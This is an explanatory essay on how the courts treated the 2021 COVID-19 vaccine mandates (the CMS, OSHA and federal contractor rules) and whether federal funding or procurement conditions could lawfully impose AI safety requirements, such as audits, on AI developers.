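# Federal funding conditions and contractor mandates after the COVID-19 vaccine litigation, and whether they could bind AI developers

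## How federal money carries rules, and the vaccine mandates of 2021

A federal funding condition is a requirement that a recipient must meet to receive or keep money from the United States government. Such conditions are old and common. A hospital that treats patients under Medicare, the federal health insurance for people aged 65 and over and some disabled people, must run an infection-control programme. A company that sells services to a federal agency must pay its staff at least the federal minimum wage. In the autumn of 2021, President Joe Biden's administration used such conditions to try to raise COVID-19 vaccination rates, once through health funding and once through federal contracts. It also issued a workplace regulation with a similar aim.

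On 13 January 2022 the Supreme Court let the health-funding rule take effect and blocked the workplace regulation. Lower courts blocked the contract measure, and President Biden later rescinded it. Several leading AI developers now sell to federal agencies, so these cases are a recent guide to whether the government could make AI safety requirements a condition of federal spending.

### Regulations and conditions

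A regulation binds everyone it covers, whatever their dealings with the government. One example is the November 2021 rule from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency for workplace safety. According to the Supreme Court's opinion in *NFIB v. OSHA* (2022), the rule made employers with 100 or more staff require workers either to be vaccinated or to test weekly and wear masks at work. Employers risked fines of up to $13,653 for an ordinary violation and $136,532 for a wilful one. They could not avoid the rule by turning down federal money.

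A funding condition binds those who take the money. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) oversees Medicare as well as Medicaid, the insurance scheme for people on low incomes. It published its own vaccination rule on 5 November 2021, the same day as OSHA. The rule required funded facilities to have vaccinated staff, with medical and religious exemptions. A hospital that objected could legally leave both programmes, but few could afford to because Medicare is the largest payer for health care. JD Supra's *CMS Vaccine Mandate Upheld* calls participation "technically voluntary, but practically compelled".

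In practice, funding conditions and direct regulation overlap. The usual sanction for breaking a condition is loss of the money, but the Supreme Court's *Biden v. Missouri* (2022) notes that a facility in breach of the CMS rule could also face fines and a bar on payment for new admissions before CMS ended its participation. CMS also issued the condition as a regulation, through the Federal Register. The two differ in that only direct regulation can bind an organisation that takes no federal money.

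### The channels

Through a grant, an agency pays for work that serves a public purpose, such as university research, rather than buying something for its own use. The agency attaches terms to the award, and the recipient accepts them by taking the money. Grants and contracts have separate rules, so a measure aimed at one may not cover the other. The 2021 order on contractors excluded grants, as Judge Grant (2022) noted in *State of Georgia v. President of the United States*, writing for the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Georgia, Alabama and Florida.

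A condition of participation is a requirement a health facility must meet before Medicare or Medicaid will pay it. CMS sets such conditions for 21 types of provider and supplier. Its 2021 vaccination rule, *Medicare and Medicaid Programs; Omnibus COVID-19 Health Care Staff Vaccination*, changed the conditions for 15 of them, from hospitals and nursing homes to dialysis centres. The rule did not apply directly to physicians' offices, which CMS does not regulate. CMS also left out portable X-ray suppliers, reasoning that they work under contract to other facilities and would come under the rule indirectly.

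For AI, purchasing is the more important channel. The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) governs most federal buying, and an agency's power to set terms varies considerably with the purchasing route it uses. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, described these routes in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* in 2026. The most common route for AI is the commercial purchase under Part 12 of the FAR, in which an agency buys a product already on the market. Part 12 limits the agency's ability to add requirements beyond those customary in the trade. The seller's standard terms, including its acceptable-use policy, are the starting point. An agency can ask for more, but the seller has to agree and often wants extra payment.

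Agencies have the most freedom to write their own terms when they negotiate a contract under Part 15. That route is slower and requires more procedure, and Tillipman finds that agencies often avoid it for AI. Many instead order from the General Services Administration (GSA) Schedule, a set of master agreements that GSA negotiates with suppliers for other agencies to use. The ordering agencies inherit GSA's terms and have little authority to change them, so one clause in a master agreement can apply to many agencies' purchases. One such clause, GSAR 552.239-7001 (the GSA AI clause), has set terms for government data in large language models since October 2026.

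The Federal Acquisition Regulation does not govern other transaction agreements. Agencies use these agreements for research, prototypes and some production, and the terms are whatever the two sides negotiate. In 2025 the Department of Defense used them for awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. This flexibility can let an agency obtain broad rights over a model or let the developer add restrictions.

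Agencies also get AI inside other products. Many get a tool such as Microsoft Copilot or Google Gemini as an add-on to software they already license, and they would have to reopen the whole licence to change the AI terms. Sometimes a cloud provider hosts the model, or an integrator (a contractor that assembles systems from other companies' products) builds it into a larger system. The developer may then have no contract with the agency. To bind the developer, the government needs a flow-down, which is a duty on the main contractor to impose a clause on its subcontractors. Executive Order 14042, the order behind the contractor mandate, used a flow-down that required contractors and subcontractors "at any tier" to put the clause into the subcontracts below them.

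Conditions also differ in how much of a supplier's business they cover. A product condition applies only to the good, service or AI model that the government buys, while a company-wide condition applies to everything the supplier does, including models it never sells to the government. For example, an agency would be setting a product condition if it required test results for the model it was buying, and a company-wide condition if it required them for every model the developer trains. The contractor mandate fell between the two. OMB (2021), the White House budget office, which had to approve the mandate's terms, treated employees as covered if someone at their site was likely to work on a federal contract, even if they did no federal work themselves. The mandate did not cover staff at the same company's other sites.

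### How a condition can fail in court

An agency has only the powers Congress gives it, so a challenge usually starts with the statute. The Medicare statute lets the health secretary hold hospitals to requirements he finds necessary for the "health and safety" of patients. The contractor mandate relied on the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949, or Procurement Act, which lets the President set policies he considers necessary to carry it out. The Act's stated purpose is an "economical and efficient system" of federal purchasing.

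Courts may also look for a nexus, or link, between the condition and the purpose of the statute or programme behind it. OMB tried to show one for the contractor mandate by estimating the cost of sick leave. It put the average contractor's wage at $31.51 an hour and the absence after an infection at up to eight working days, or up to about $2,016 per worker. It expected suppliers to pass such costs on to the government through higher prices or poorer work, and reasoned that vaccination would make purchasing cheaper. Whether such a link is enough depends on how a court reads the Procurement Act, and the courts of appeals have read it differently.

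Under the major questions doctrine, Congress must speak clearly if it means to give an agency a power of vast economic and political significance. The Supreme Court repeated that rule in *NFIB v. OSHA*, and Justice Neil Gorsuch's concurrence used the doctrine's name, as he had in a 2019 dissent. A broadly worded statute may therefore support a routine requirement but not a momentous one. How strictly the doctrine applies to conditions on federal money is disputed.

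A condition with a sound statute behind it can still fail on procedure. Agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule and take comments before it binds anyone. All three vaccine measures skipped that step:

- CMS claimed "good cause", arguing that delay would endanger patients as winter approached and the Delta variant spread.
- OSHA used a power to issue emergency standards, which requires it to show that workers face a grave danger and that the standard is necessary to protect them. It had used the power nine times before.
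- OMB argued that the ordinary procedure did not apply to a decision it made on the President's behalf, and that the pandemic justified a waiver if it did.

Courts also review whether an agency examined the relevant data and explained its choice. OMB argued that this review did not extend to presidential decisions either, which is one practical difference between an executive order on contracts and an agency rule on funding.

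Even when Congress has clearly authorised a funding condition, a court can strike it down if it makes recipients give up a constitutional right, such as freedom of speech outside the funded programme.

Much of this happens before any final judgment. A preliminary injunction is a court order that blocks a measure while the case against it continues. As Grant states the test, the challenger must show that it is likely to win, that it will suffer irreparable injury without the order, that this injury outweighs the harm to the other side, and that the order would not damage the public interest. When the government is the defendant, the last two points merge. A stay suspends a rule, or another court's order, until the litigation ends. The Supreme Court granted stays in both of its vaccine cases. The stay in the OSHA case suspended the rule itself, while the stay in the CMS case suspended two injunctions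 against the CMS rule, allowing that rule to take effect.

### The three mandates

On 9 September 2021, President Biden announced the vaccination plan, which aimed to cover two-thirds of all American workers, and signed Executive Order 14042. Under the order, agencies had to put a clause into their contracts that required compliance with the guidance of a federal task force, but the order did not mention a vaccine deadline. The task force then wrote the vaccination requirement, and OMB certified that it would promote economy and efficiency. Under the final version, staff had until 18 January 2022 to be vaccinated. Contracts at or below a threshold, generally $250,000, were exempt, as were subcontracts solely for products.

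Justice Clarence Thomas, who dissented in *Biden v. Missouri*, put the number of health workers covered by the CMS rule at 10 million, while AJMC's *Supreme Court Yes to Health Care COVID-19 Vaccine Mandates, No for Businesses* reported more than 17 million at about 76,000 facilities. In the table, the votes for the CMS rule come from the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG), and those for the OSHA rule come from NAAG's *Supreme Court Report*.

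| Measure | Legal basis | People covered | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMS rule | Medicare and Medicaid statutes | 10 million to 17 million health workers | Supreme Court let it take effect, 5–4 |
| OSHA rule | Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 | 84.2 million employees | Supreme Court blocked it, 6–3 |
| Contractor mandate | Procurement Act, through Executive Order 14042 | Staff on covered federal contracts, and colleagues at the same sites | Lower courts blocked it; President Biden later rescinded it |

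CMS withdrew its rule with effect from 4 August 2023. A court in Kentucky blocked the contractor mandate in three states in late 2021, and on 7 December a court in Georgia blocked it nationwide. OMB then told agencies not to enforce the clauses while the litigation continued, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Order 14042 Requirements for COVID-19 Vaccination of Federal Contractors*. In August 2022 the Eleventh Circuit agreed that the mandate was probably unlawful but narrowed the Georgia order to the parties in the case. Morrison Foerster's *Eleventh Circuit Narrows Scope of Nationwide Preliminary Injunction of Contractor Vax Mandate*, a law firm's briefing, lists them as seven states, their agencies and the members of a construction trade group. Injunctions in other courts concerned seventeen more states. For a time, the same clause could therefore be enforceable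 against one supplier but not against its competitor.

### The question for AI

Congress or the executive branch could try to use the same channels for AI, for example with a clause that requires a developer to test its models for dangerous capabilities or to report serious incidents. It is unclear whether courts would uphold such terms, and whether the terms would change what developers do. There are three main views. The first is that conditions on federal money are more likely to survive a legal challenge than direct regulation, because the government has more freedom to set terms for those it pays than to command everyone else. The second is that the contractor mandate's defeat means a far-reaching condition needs the same clear authority from Congress as a regulation would. The third is that contract terms are a poor substitute for public law even when they are valid.

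## The view that funding conditions are sturdier than direct regulation

The case for this view starts with two Supreme Court decisions on 13 January 2022. The Court blocked the OSHA rule by 6 votes to 3, but by 5 to 4 it let the CMS rule, which was attached to federal funding, take effect. The CMS rule survived even though it was stricter for the workers it covered, since it did not allow regular testing as an alternative to vaccination.

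Besides the votes, supporters of the view can point to three facts that counted in the government's favour. Congress had given the health secretary wide discretion over the terms on which facilities join Medicare and Medicaid, CMS had used that discretion for many years, and hospitals had grown accustomed to detailed conditions.

### The reasoning in *Biden v. Missouri*

Two federal district courts blocked the CMS rule in late November 2021. An appeals court then narrowed one of the orders, leaving the rule blocked in 24 states, according to *Injunction of CMS Vaccine Mandate Lifted for Most States*, a notice from the nursing home trade association AHCA/NCAL. The government applied to the Supreme Court on 16 December. The justices heard argument on 7 January and ruled on 13 January, according to the docket, *No. 21A240* (2021).

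The majority began with the statute's "health and safety" provision on hospitals, 42 U.S.C. 1395x(e)(9). The secretary had found that vaccination would make health workers less likely to catch the virus and pass it on. Medicare and Medicaid patients were especially vulnerable because many were old, disabled or already ill, and in many facilities 35% or more of the staff were unvaccinated. He had also found that some patients were avoiding care for fear of catching the virus from staff, and that staff absences were disrupting treatment. The majority concluded that the rule fitted "neatly" within the statute's language. Because Congress had left the judgement of what was necessary to the secretary, the states had to show either that his judgement was unreasonable or that the statute did not cover this kind of requirement.

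The states argued that the statute allowed only administrative rules about how Medicare and Medicaid run. The majority answered that CMS already regulated how soon after admission a doctor must examine a hospital patient, how hospitals obtain and transplant organs, and who may use radiology equipment. CMS also required dieticians in nursing homes to have at least 900 hours of supervised practice, and hospitals to run programmes to prevent and control infectious diseases. It had justified all these conditions by its power to protect patients' health and safety, and the states did not dispute that they were valid.

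At oral argument, the justices asked Missouri's lawyer whether the secretary could require hospital staff to wear gloves, sterilise instruments and wash their hands at set intervals. The lawyer agreed, and said the secretary had authority for "all kinds of infection control measures". After that concession, the states could no longer argue that infection control was outside the secretary's powers, and had to explain why vaccination differed in kind from handwashing. The majority accepted that the rule went further than any earlier condition, but attributed this to the scale of the pandemic.

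The majority also treated vaccination as a normal part of health work, since health workers around the country ordinarily had to be vaccinated against diseases such as hepatitis B, influenza and measles. Those requirements came mostly from the states, and CMS had cited this as a major reason for not setting its own before. The American Medical Association and the American Public Health Association filed briefs supporting the rule, and the majority took such support as a sign that the requirement was a predictable use of the secretary's powers.

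The states had several further objections, and the majority rejected them all:

- **Notice and comment.** The majority accepted CMS's argument about the coming winter as good cause for skipping the comment period. Taking two months to prepare a 73-page rule did not undermine that claim.
- **The quality of the decision.** CMS had adequately explained why it chose vaccination over testing, why it included workers who had already had COVID-19, and why it had stopped merely encouraging vaccination. It had also considered staff shortages in rural areas. A court's task was only to check that the agency had stayed within a "zone of reasonableness".
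- **Consultation with the states.** CMS could consult state agencies after issuing the rule, during the delayed comment period.
- **Federal control of medicine.** The Medicare statute bars federal officials from controlling how facilities practise medicine or whom they employ. The majority replied that the states' reading of this ban would make nearly every condition of participation unlawful.

The majority closes its opinion by stating that a pandemic does not let an agency use a power that Congress has not given it, but is also no reason to limit a power the agency has long been recognised to have. It treated the CMS rule as an exercise of a long-recognised power. This principle helps an agency with a long record of similar conditions more than one setting a new kind of condition.

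### The dissents

Justice Thomas, joined by Justices Alito, Gorsuch and Barrett, wrote for four of the Supreme Court's nine justices. He began with two general provisions that let CMS make rules for administering Medicare and Medicaid. In his view, a vaccine mandate had at most a "tangential" connection to running those programmes. The government had largely conceded at argument that these provisions were not enough by themselves. It relied instead on separate statutes for each of the 15 types of facility.

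Thomas found this collection too scattered to support a national mandate. For 5 of the 15 types, the statute had no "health and safety" language. Most of the other provisions were definitions. The definition of a hospital, for example, lists requirements such as 24-hour nursing, clinical records and bylaws, followed by other requirements for health and safety. Courts usually read a general phrase at the end of a list as covering things similar to the items before it. On that reading, the secretary could add administrative requirements but could not order vaccination. Only the statute on long-term care mentioned an infection-control programme, and long-term care facilities employed about 10% of the workers covered. Thomas added that Congress knew how to authorise a vaccine mandate, as it had for Peace Corps volunteers.

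The majority replied in a footnote that the five types of facility whose statutes lacked safety language employed less than 3% of the workers covered. It added that those statutes could be read as incorporating the safety powers that applied to the other facilities. Even if they could not be read that way, CMS had written the rule so that the rest would stand if a court struck down one part.

The disagreement over past practice was harder to resolve. Thomas argued that an agency's own regulations cannot prove what Congress allowed it to do. The majority's argument is weak here, because an agency could gradually widen its powers if every unchallenged rule counted as evidence for the next. Thomas also thought the existing rules were weak precedents, because any that dealt with immunisation required facilities only to offer residents a vaccine, which residents could refuse. But Missouri had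 accepted that the secretary could impose infection-control measures on staff, which is hard to reconcile with Thomas's reading of the hospital statute.

Thomas also relied on the major questions doctrine. He wrote that the rule affected millions of workers and moved into an area that states normally govern, so Congress should have authorised it clearly. The majority opinion does not mention the doctrine. The majority may have thought the statute was clear enough to satisfy it, or that the doctrine did not apply to this kind of condition. The first explanation would give funding conditions on AI developers no special protection, while the second would help them considerably.

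Justice Alito wrote a separate dissent, which the same three colleagues joined. He argued that even if CMS had the power to require vaccination, it had broken the law by not asking for comments first. Vaccines had been widely available for ten months before the rule. Biden announced the mandate on 9 September, and CMS published it almost two months later, with the first compliance deadline a month after that. Alito did not think an agency moving that slowly could claim an emergency, and he warned that agencies would learn to "regulate first and listen later".

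The majority allowed CMS to skip the comment period because of the agency's findings about a specific danger in the coming winter. An agency that wanted to impose an AI condition without a comment period would need a similarly specific reason to hurry, and general concern about fast-moving technology would probably not be enough.

### Why the OSHA rule failed

In *NFIB v. OSHA*, the majority decided that the Occupational Safety and Health Act did not plainly authorise the vaccinate-or-test rule. According to NAAG, the majority reasoned that the Act empowers the labour secretary to set workplace safety standards, whereas COVID-19 was a "universal risk" that people faced in daily life. OSHA could have written narrower rules for jobs with special risks. It had never adopted a public health measure this broad in half a century, and the majority took that as a sign that the agency had gone too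 far. The justices also noted that a worker cannot undo a vaccination at the end of the day.

The majority declined to weigh the rule's costs against its benefits, saying that such trade-offs were for elected representatives. OSHA estimated that the rule would save more than 6,500 lives and prevent over 250,000 hospital admissions in six months. The challengers predicted billions of dollars in costs and hundreds of thousands of resignations. Justices Breyer, Sotomayor and Kagan dissented, arguing that the Act covered "new hazards" at work, that the virus was one, and that the majority had invented a limit not in the statute.

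The comparison partly supports the view. In both cases the Court asked what Congress had assigned the agency to do. CMS's duties included protecting patients in the facilities it paid, and its rule protected those patients. OSHA was responsible for protecting workers from hazards of work, but most of the danger its rule addressed also existed outside work. The CMS rule also covered far fewer people.

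The majority in *Biden v. Missouri* treated the case as an ordinary question of statutory interpretation and did not argue that the government has more power when it is paying. A regulator with an equally broad statute and an equally long record might also have won. Some judges later defended the contractor mandate by arguing that the government was acting as a buyer, but other courts still blocked it.

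Seven of the nine justices voted either for both rules or against both. Only Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh voted differently on the two, and both majority opinions were unsigned, so neither justice explained his own reasons. The two cases are therefore good evidence that a condition can survive when Congress has given an agency broad power over a programme and the agency has often used it, but weaker evidence that federal money alone makes the legal difference.

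### What happened after the ruling

The ruling was a stay, not a final judgment, and Alito stressed that it meant only that the government was likely to win. In practice, though, it ended most of the litigation. The Eighth Circuit (2022) cancelled the Missouri injunction on 11 April. The Fifth Circuit (2022) cancelled the Louisiana injunction on 13 June, with both sides' agreement, and expressed no opinion on Louisiana's other claims.

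Ten states, including Missouri, then asked the Supreme Court to take up the case again. It refused on 3 October, as the American Health Law Association's *Supreme Court Won’t Consider Renewed Challenge to Health Care Worker Mandate* (2022) reported. According to SCOTUSblog's *Missouri v. Biden*, the petition had raised statutory objections as well as constitutional ones, including that the rule exceeded Congress's power to attach terms to spending and that it unlawfully made states carry out federal policy. The Court's refusal did not decide either constitutional question.

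A facility had to adopt a policy requiring its staff to complete a first course of vaccination. The policy had to cover employees, volunteers and contract workers, including those who never treated patients. It did not have to cover people who worked entirely from home or occasional visitors such as lift inspectors. The facility also had to keep confidential vaccination records, decide on exemption requests and plan for staff who were not yet vaccinated.

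Lawful exemptions aside, CMS treated any vaccination rate below 100% as a breach. But it later reduced how often inspectors had to check compliance, according to APIC's *CMS Revises HCP COVID Vaccination Guidance*, a notice from an association of infection-control specialists. Under the revised guidance, inspectors checked at points such as a facility's initial certification or standard recertification. CMS could make these checks because it already had a system to inspect the facilities it paid. A new condition on AI developers would have no such system unless the government built one or relied on outside auditors.

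Most of the available evidence on vaccination and staffing concerns nursing homes. In early data, their staff vaccination rates ranged from 31% to 82%, according to *Association of COVID-19 Vaccination Rates of Staff and COVID-19 Illness and Death*. *Measures to Prevent and Control COVID-19 in Skilled Nursing Facilities*, a review of published research, found that state and federal mandates raised staff vaccination by several percentage points without a notable effect on staffing levels, although many people had feared that mandates would drive staff away. The review cites only one study of the federal mandate.

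The evidence on state mandates is more detailed. *Association of State COVID-19 Vaccine Mandates With Staff Vaccination Coverage* (McGarry, Gandhi and colleagues, 2022) tracked nursing homes in 38 states. Vaccination rose more in states with a mandate than in states without one, and reported staff shortages did not get worse. These state mandates differ from the CMS rule, so the results cannot show that a funding condition works better than other mandates. But they make it more plausible that the CMS rule raised vaccination without causing mass resignations.

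Encouraging vaccination seems to have achieved less. Surveys and non-randomised studies in the same review linked education campaigns to higher vaccination rates, but a trial that randomly assigned groups found no significant improvement among staff or residents.

It is less clear whether the extra vaccinations protected residents. The review describes a study of 15,042 nursing facilities in which a 10% rise in staff vaccination reduced cases and deaths among residents and staff before the Omicron variant arrived in December 2021. During the Omicron period, higher staff vaccination was no longer associated with better outcomes. The CMS rule took effect in early 2022, so it probably came too late to produce the benefits seen earlier.

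The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) chose to end the rule. Its *Medicare and Medicaid Programs; Policy and Regulatory Changes* (2023) gives several reasons: more people had been vaccinated, infections and deaths had fallen, the disease had become less severe, and more people had immunity from infection. The federal public health emergency had expired on 11 May 2023. CMS published the withdrawal on 5 June and said it would not enforce the rule in the two months before the withdrawal took effect.

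The rule also had a time limit. CMS had issued it as an interim rule, which Medicare law normally gives the agency three years to finalize. Without a final rule or exceptional circumstances, the requirement would have lapsed in November 2024. An agency that skips the comment period to act quickly may therefore have to complete the full process later if it wants the condition to last.

CMS planned to keep some pressure on facilities through quality measures, such as the percentage of health workers who were up to date with their vaccinations. A poor score could affect a hospital's public rating and some of its payments, but could no longer be a reason to exclude the hospital from Medicare. CMS also made permanent an earlier rule that nursing homes must educate residents and staff about COVID-19 vaccines and offer them the vaccines. These are milder uses of the same funding relationship. An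 agency could use similar methods for AI, for example by giving safety test results some weight when comparing bids instead of refusing to buy from any developer without them.

### Proposals to use federal purchasing for AI safety

Several researchers have proposed that governments use their purchasing power to make AI developers accept outside checks. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed proposal, calls for independent experts to verify leading developers' safety and security claims and to assess their systems and practices. The auditors would see unpublished company information, such as details of training and internal governance.

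Under a proposal by Brundage and colleagues, a government could require an audit before it buys AI services for high-stakes uses such as health care or defence. The government would specify which risks the audit must cover, how thorough it must be and what accreditation the auditors need. Brundage and colleagues call purchasing rules a potential "middle-ground" between a mandate for the whole industry and no government action.

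They define four levels of assurance. The first matches the best of current practice, and they recommend it as a baseline for all developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems. At the second, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors get more access and examine the company more broadly. The third and fourth are not yet feasible. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company.

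A purchasing rule set at the first level would share one strength of the CMS rule, because it would require something that part of the industry already does. But it would lack the CMS rule's precedents, since Missouri had to accept a long list of earlier health conditions, while federal AI terms such as the GSA AI clause are recent. It is also unclear which existing statute would authorize it, as the "health and safety" provision did for the CMS rule. Brundage and colleagues address their recommendation to "policymakers" in general, so either Congress or an agency could act on it.

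The proposed scope of the audits creates another difficulty. Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should examine the whole organisation, including models a company uses only internally, its protection against theft and how it makes safety decisions, because much of the risk does not come from any single product. In a contract, this would be a company-wide condition, which would be harder to connect to the government's purchase than a condition on the product. But a product condition could leave out the internal models and company practices that the auditors most need to see. The CMS rule faced less of this problem because it applied to people working in or for the facilities whose patients the statute protected.

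Brundage and colleagues also recommend that government contracts require leading AI companies to have explicit insurance for AI-related risks. Some insurers have begun to exclude AI harms from general policies, while others sell specialised cover. If it were clear who would pay for a failure, businesses using AI would have a financial reason to prefer audited models, which would give developers a reason to seek audits. But Brundage and colleagues think insurance is best suited to the operational risks of using AI, and are less confident that it can deal with the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models.

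*AI Governance through Markets* (Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) suggests another version, in which developers would have to meet set risk-assessment benchmarks to gain easier access to valuable contracts. Its main example is the US military, which has an annual budget of $916 billion. Companies that want military contracts design and test their products to the military's standards, which foreign suppliers must also meet. The paper also suggests the Department of Defense's three-tier cybersecurity certification for suppliers as a possible model for AI. The budget figure overstates the government's buying power because it includes pay and other costs besides purchases, but the example does show how a large customer can influence suppliers.

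Moreira Tomei and colleagues are less convincing when they present medical device clearance as a parallel for what large buyers could require. Under the 510(k) process of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), a manufacturer shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already lawfully on sale. The FDA imposes this requirement as a regulator, whether or not the government buys the device. The process may be a useful model for designing an AI test, but it is direct regulation and cannot show that purchasing conditions would achieve the same result.

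Both groups acknowledge limits. Moreira Tomei and colleagues note that the cost of meeting defence standards can keep smaller companies out and reduce competition. They also say AI still needs widely applicable measures of safety and reliability, and they do not claim that market forces alone can protect the public.

Brundage and colleagues worry about weak audits. Existing regulations contain few substantive safety standards, so it is unclear what auditors should check beyond a company's own policies and the rules already in force. Demand for audits could also grow faster than the supply of qualified auditors, which would encourage auditors to be less thorough. A purchasing rule that took effect too early might then lead auditors to issue certificates without much scrutiny.

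Brundage and colleagues accept that purchasing rules cannot reach every developer. Some do not sell to government agencies, and a few, such as Safe Superintelligence, do not prioritize releasing products. They therefore see purchasing rules as a starting point that could improve the government's own use of AI and provide lessons for other settings. For wider coverage, they discuss a legal requirement for audits of all AI systems or companies above a set threshold, whether or not the government is a customer.

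## The view that conditions need the same clear authority from Congress

The second view rests mainly on the contractor mandate, which lost in three of the four federal appeals courts that ruled on it. Grant wrote the first opinion against it in August 2022. The Fifth Circuit's *State of Louisiana v. Biden* (2022) followed in December, and the Sixth Circuit's *Commonwealth of Ky. v. Joseph R. Biden* (2023) in January. The Ninth Circuit's *Kristin Mayes v. Joseph Biden* (2023) upheld the mandate in April.

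People who hold this view accept that the government can choose its suppliers and set terms for them. Grant did too, citing a 1940 Supreme Court decision, but she added that this power belongs to Congress before it belongs to the President. Congress could have made vaccination a term of federal contracts, so the question was whether it had let the President do so. On this reasoning, a President who wants to use contracts for a large new purpose needs a statute that clearly allows it, just as a regulator would.

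### How the administration built the mandate

The administration assembled the mandate from four documents, issued over three weeks:

1. Executive Order 14042, of 9 September 2021, bound contractors with new or renewed contracts to guidance from the Safer Federal Workforce Task Force, a body President Biden had created on his first day in office.
2. The task force published its guidance on 24 September. Contractors had to have their staff vaccinated by 8 December, a deadline the task force later moved to January, and to follow rules on masks and distancing. Workers could claim an exemption for a disability or a religious belief.
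3. OMB approved the guidance in a short finding that it would reduce absence and labour costs.
4. On 30 September the FAR Council, which writes the Federal Acquisition Regulation, sent agencies a sample clause. A contractor who signed it agreed to follow all of the task force's guidance, including its answers to frequently asked questions, "as amended" while the contract ran.

Soon after Louisiana, Indiana and Mississippi sued, OMB replaced its short finding with the longer analysis of sick-leave costs. The Sixth Circuit suggested that OMB may have seen how vulnerable the first version was.

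The open-ended clause let the administration change the requirement without renegotiating each contract. An AI clause might well copy this design, because safety tests go out of date quickly. But the clause also committed contractors to rules that nobody had written yet. The Fifth Circuit said that vaccination was the main element of the guidance only "for the moment".

The mandate's size also counted against it. About a fifth of the US labour force works for federal contractors. Exemptions made the number of people covered smaller than that, but the Sixth Circuit doubted that they left many people out, because the guidance reached anyone working even "in connection with" a federal contract. The court put the number affected at tens of millions.

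### *Kahn* and the nexus test

The case depended on how the President's power to carry out the Procurement Act relates to the Act's stated purpose. The government read the two provisions as a single grant of power, which would let the President issue any order that made federal purchasing more economical and efficient unless the Act prohibited it.

The D.C. Circuit's *American Federation of Labor and Congress of Industrial Organizations v. Kahn* (1979) supported this reading. To slow inflation, President Jimmy Carter's administration planned to refuse contracts above $5 million to companies that ignored its voluntary wage and price standards. The Justice Department's *Wage and Price Standards in Government Procurement* (1978) had advised that the president had the power to do this. A group of labour unions sued. The full court heard the case on 13 June 1979 and ruled for the government nine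 days later.

Chief Judge J. Skelly Wright, writing for the majority, looked for a "sufficiently close nexus" between the policy and the Act's goals of economy and efficiency. He found one because the government would probably pay less for what it bought if companies held down their prices. The government might sometimes have to turn away the lowest bidder, but the majority accepted the President's judgement that savings on other contracts would outweigh the cost. Wright added that the ruling did not give the President a "blank check". Two judges in the majority wrote separately to stress how narrow the decision was, and three judges dissented.

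Later panels of the same court made the test easier to pass. In 2003, one upheld an order that required contractors to post notices about union rights, on the theory that better-informed workers are more productive. The panel admitted that the link might "seem attenuated" and that the order could raise costs.

The main weakness of the nexus test is that a court that asks only for a plausible link will rarely strike an order down, because almost anything that makes workers healthier or happier might save an employer money. Grant conceded that the mandate might "stand up nicely" under such a test. The judges who ruled against the mandate therefore had to reject the test or find a limit outside it.

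### The rulings against the mandate

Grant rejected the test. She pointed out that the Act lets the President carry out "this subtitle", which she took to mean roughly 170 sections of purchasing law. A statement of purpose can help a court interpret those sections but cannot add to them. On her reading, the President can only tell officials how to use powers that Congress has already given them. She therefore asked whether agencies could have required vaccination in all their contracts without an order from him.

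She concluded that they could not. When an agency invites bids, it has to describe what it needs in terms of function, performance or design. It may add restrictive conditions only as far as its needs require or another law allows. The vaccination clause applied whatever the agency was buying. It also shut out capable bidders, although the Act requires agencies to seek full and open competition. When Congress has wanted contractors to serve a wider policy, it has usually passed a law for that purpose. Grant's examples include a minimum wage for service contractors, a ban on companies convicted of air pollution crimes, and a 2018 law that lets agencies refuse suppliers that fall short on cybersecurity.

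Grant used the major questions doctrine, without naming it, to support this reading. She wrote that a vaccination requirement in every contract across broad categories of purchasing was significant enough to require clear authorisation from Congress. Most of her opinion concerns the text, and she would probably have reached the same result without the doctrine.

Her reading of the Act does not bind later courts, however, because no other judge on the panel joined it. Judge Edmondson agreed with the result in a short opinion, writing that he could "easily believe" the challengers had a reasonable chance of winning, but he did not explain how he read the Act. Judge Anderson thought the mandate was lawful. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, notes that only the part of the opinion on the scope of the injunction clearly states the panel's view.

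All three judges agreed to narrow the nationwide injunction to the challengers, but they still barred agencies from considering which bidders were subject to the mandate when a challenger bid on a contract. Otherwise agencies could have avoided the injunction by choosing a competitor that had to comply with the mandate.

The Fifth Circuit reasoned differently. Judge Engelhardt, joined by Judge Willett, accepted that the Act's wording places "no serious limit" on the President and that courts had generally applied a lenient test. In a 1979 footnote, the Supreme Court had noted that the Act contains no specific reference to employment discrimination. Grant had treated this as a sign that the President needs a specific provision to rely on, but Engelhardt thought the rest of the 1979 opinion did not support her. He found her criticism of the nexus test "compelling", but left open whether the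 test was correct.

He relied instead on the major questions doctrine, reasoning that the mandate had vast economic and political significance and that Congress had not clearly authorised it. Engelhardt was especially worried that the government's theory had no limit. If a President could require vaccination because it reduces absence, he might also require contractors' employees to take vitamins, live in smoke-free homes or keep below a certain body mass index. The government's lawyers agreed that no court would uphold such orders, but could not say what rule would distinguish those orders from the mandate.

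Engelhardt also distinguished this order from earlier ones, which had governed how employers behaved, because its mandate used employers to regulate workers' own medical decisions.

Engelhardt's opinion gives the second view its strongest support. The government had argued that it was acting as a buyer, so a doctrine about regulators should not apply. Engelhardt replied that in this case the difference between buying and regulating was "a distinction without a difference", because the mandate covered people whose only connection to a federal contract was that they worked in the same building. But he wrote that the argument might be stronger for a mandate limited to contractors on federal job sites. A product condition on an AI model would be closer to that narrower case, while a company-wide condition would have the same problem as the mandate. The injunction he upheld had always covered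 only agreements between the federal government and the three states that sued.

The Sixth Circuit had considered the mandate first, and in January 2022 it refused, by two votes to one, to suspend an injunction covering Kentucky, Ohio and Tennessee. Federal News Network's *Appeals court deals another blow to contractor vaccine mandate* reported that the majority shared the worry about the lack of any limit. Judge Bush, joined by Judge Suhrheinrich, wanted a clear statement from Congress before letting a purchasing statute be used to make major changes in public health.

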